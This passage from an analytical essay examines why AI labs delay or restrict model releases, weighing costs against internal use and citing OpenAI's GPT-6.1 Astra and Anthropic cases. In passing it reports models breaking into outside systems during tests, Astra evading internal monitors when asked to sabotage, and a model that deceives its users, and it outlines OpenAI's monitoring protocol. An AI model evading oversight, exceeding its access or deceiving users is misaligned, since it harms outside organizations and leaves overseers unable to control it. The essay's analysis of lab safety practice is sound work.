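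The two companies' behavior that month didn't closely match their written promises. OpenAI slowed down even though its promises included an exception for competition. A lab's written policy is therefore only a rough guide to what it will do, though OpenAI was also following a rule in its framework when it held Astra back.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that labs should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment. He also thought OpenAI, which had recently lost several senior safety staff, would have lost more researchers without the pause. A safety delay may save money for a lab that would struggle to replace such people.

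### Using a model without releasing it

A lab can profit from a model that most customers can't buy. In the earlier example, a month's delay costs $90 million. If the lab earns a third of the profit of a full release during that month by selling the model to selected customers, the delay costs $60 million. If the lab's researchers also use the model, and this brings an equally valuable successor forward by a week, the lab gains another $22 million, which reduces the cost of the delay to $38 million.

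A lab can earn revenue from selling restricted access to a model. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra kept the model's most dangerous functions from the public and gave the company something exclusive to offer cybersecurity customers.

This should make labs more willing to delay a public release, but the delay also prevents less harm because the lab is already using the model. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own tests, and one of the models responsible had never been on sale. Anthropic accidentally left its models connected to the internet during tests, and they also gained access to outside organizations' systems. A model inside a lab may have access to training systems and unreleased research, and OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models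 become more capable.

OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it, and it monitors the model's actions and written reasoning. If a warning concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

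In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 24, 2026), Axios reported that both companies have unannounced models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

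OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back. If labs keep their best models to themselves, the public will see longer safety delays while much of the danger remains. Outsiders would also have more trouble knowing how far ahead each lab is, which can make a race between labs harder to restrain.

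### How much can these cases show?

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra disproves the strongest version of the retraining hypothesis, in which a lab never abandons a model it has paid to train. It is little evidence for or against weaker versions, because OpenAI might have cancelled a cheaper model sooner or released a more expensive one with the same faults.

The public record is also a biased sample. A lab that postpones a model before announcing a date may never mention the delay, and a lab that finds a fault but launches on time has even less reason to disclose the fault. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision only after a newspaper had reported it. Four of the five cases in the table come from OpenAI and the other from Anthropic, so they can't show how often labs in general delay a model with a known fault.

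Labs' stated reasons may be incomplete too. Anthropic may have been short of chips when it restricted Mythos Preview. When OpenAI slowed Astra, it had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, the government was working on a review process for new models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these could have made caution more attractive. Labs also delay models for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025 because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, according to the Wall Street Journal.

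There is also no comparison group of models with similar faults and expected sales but different training costs. The nearest pair is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released with restrictions, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled less than four weeks later. But their faults were different. Access restrictions and filters can limit what criminals do with a model that is good at hacking, but they are much less useful against a model that deceives its own users. That difference could explain both decisions, whatever each model cost to train.
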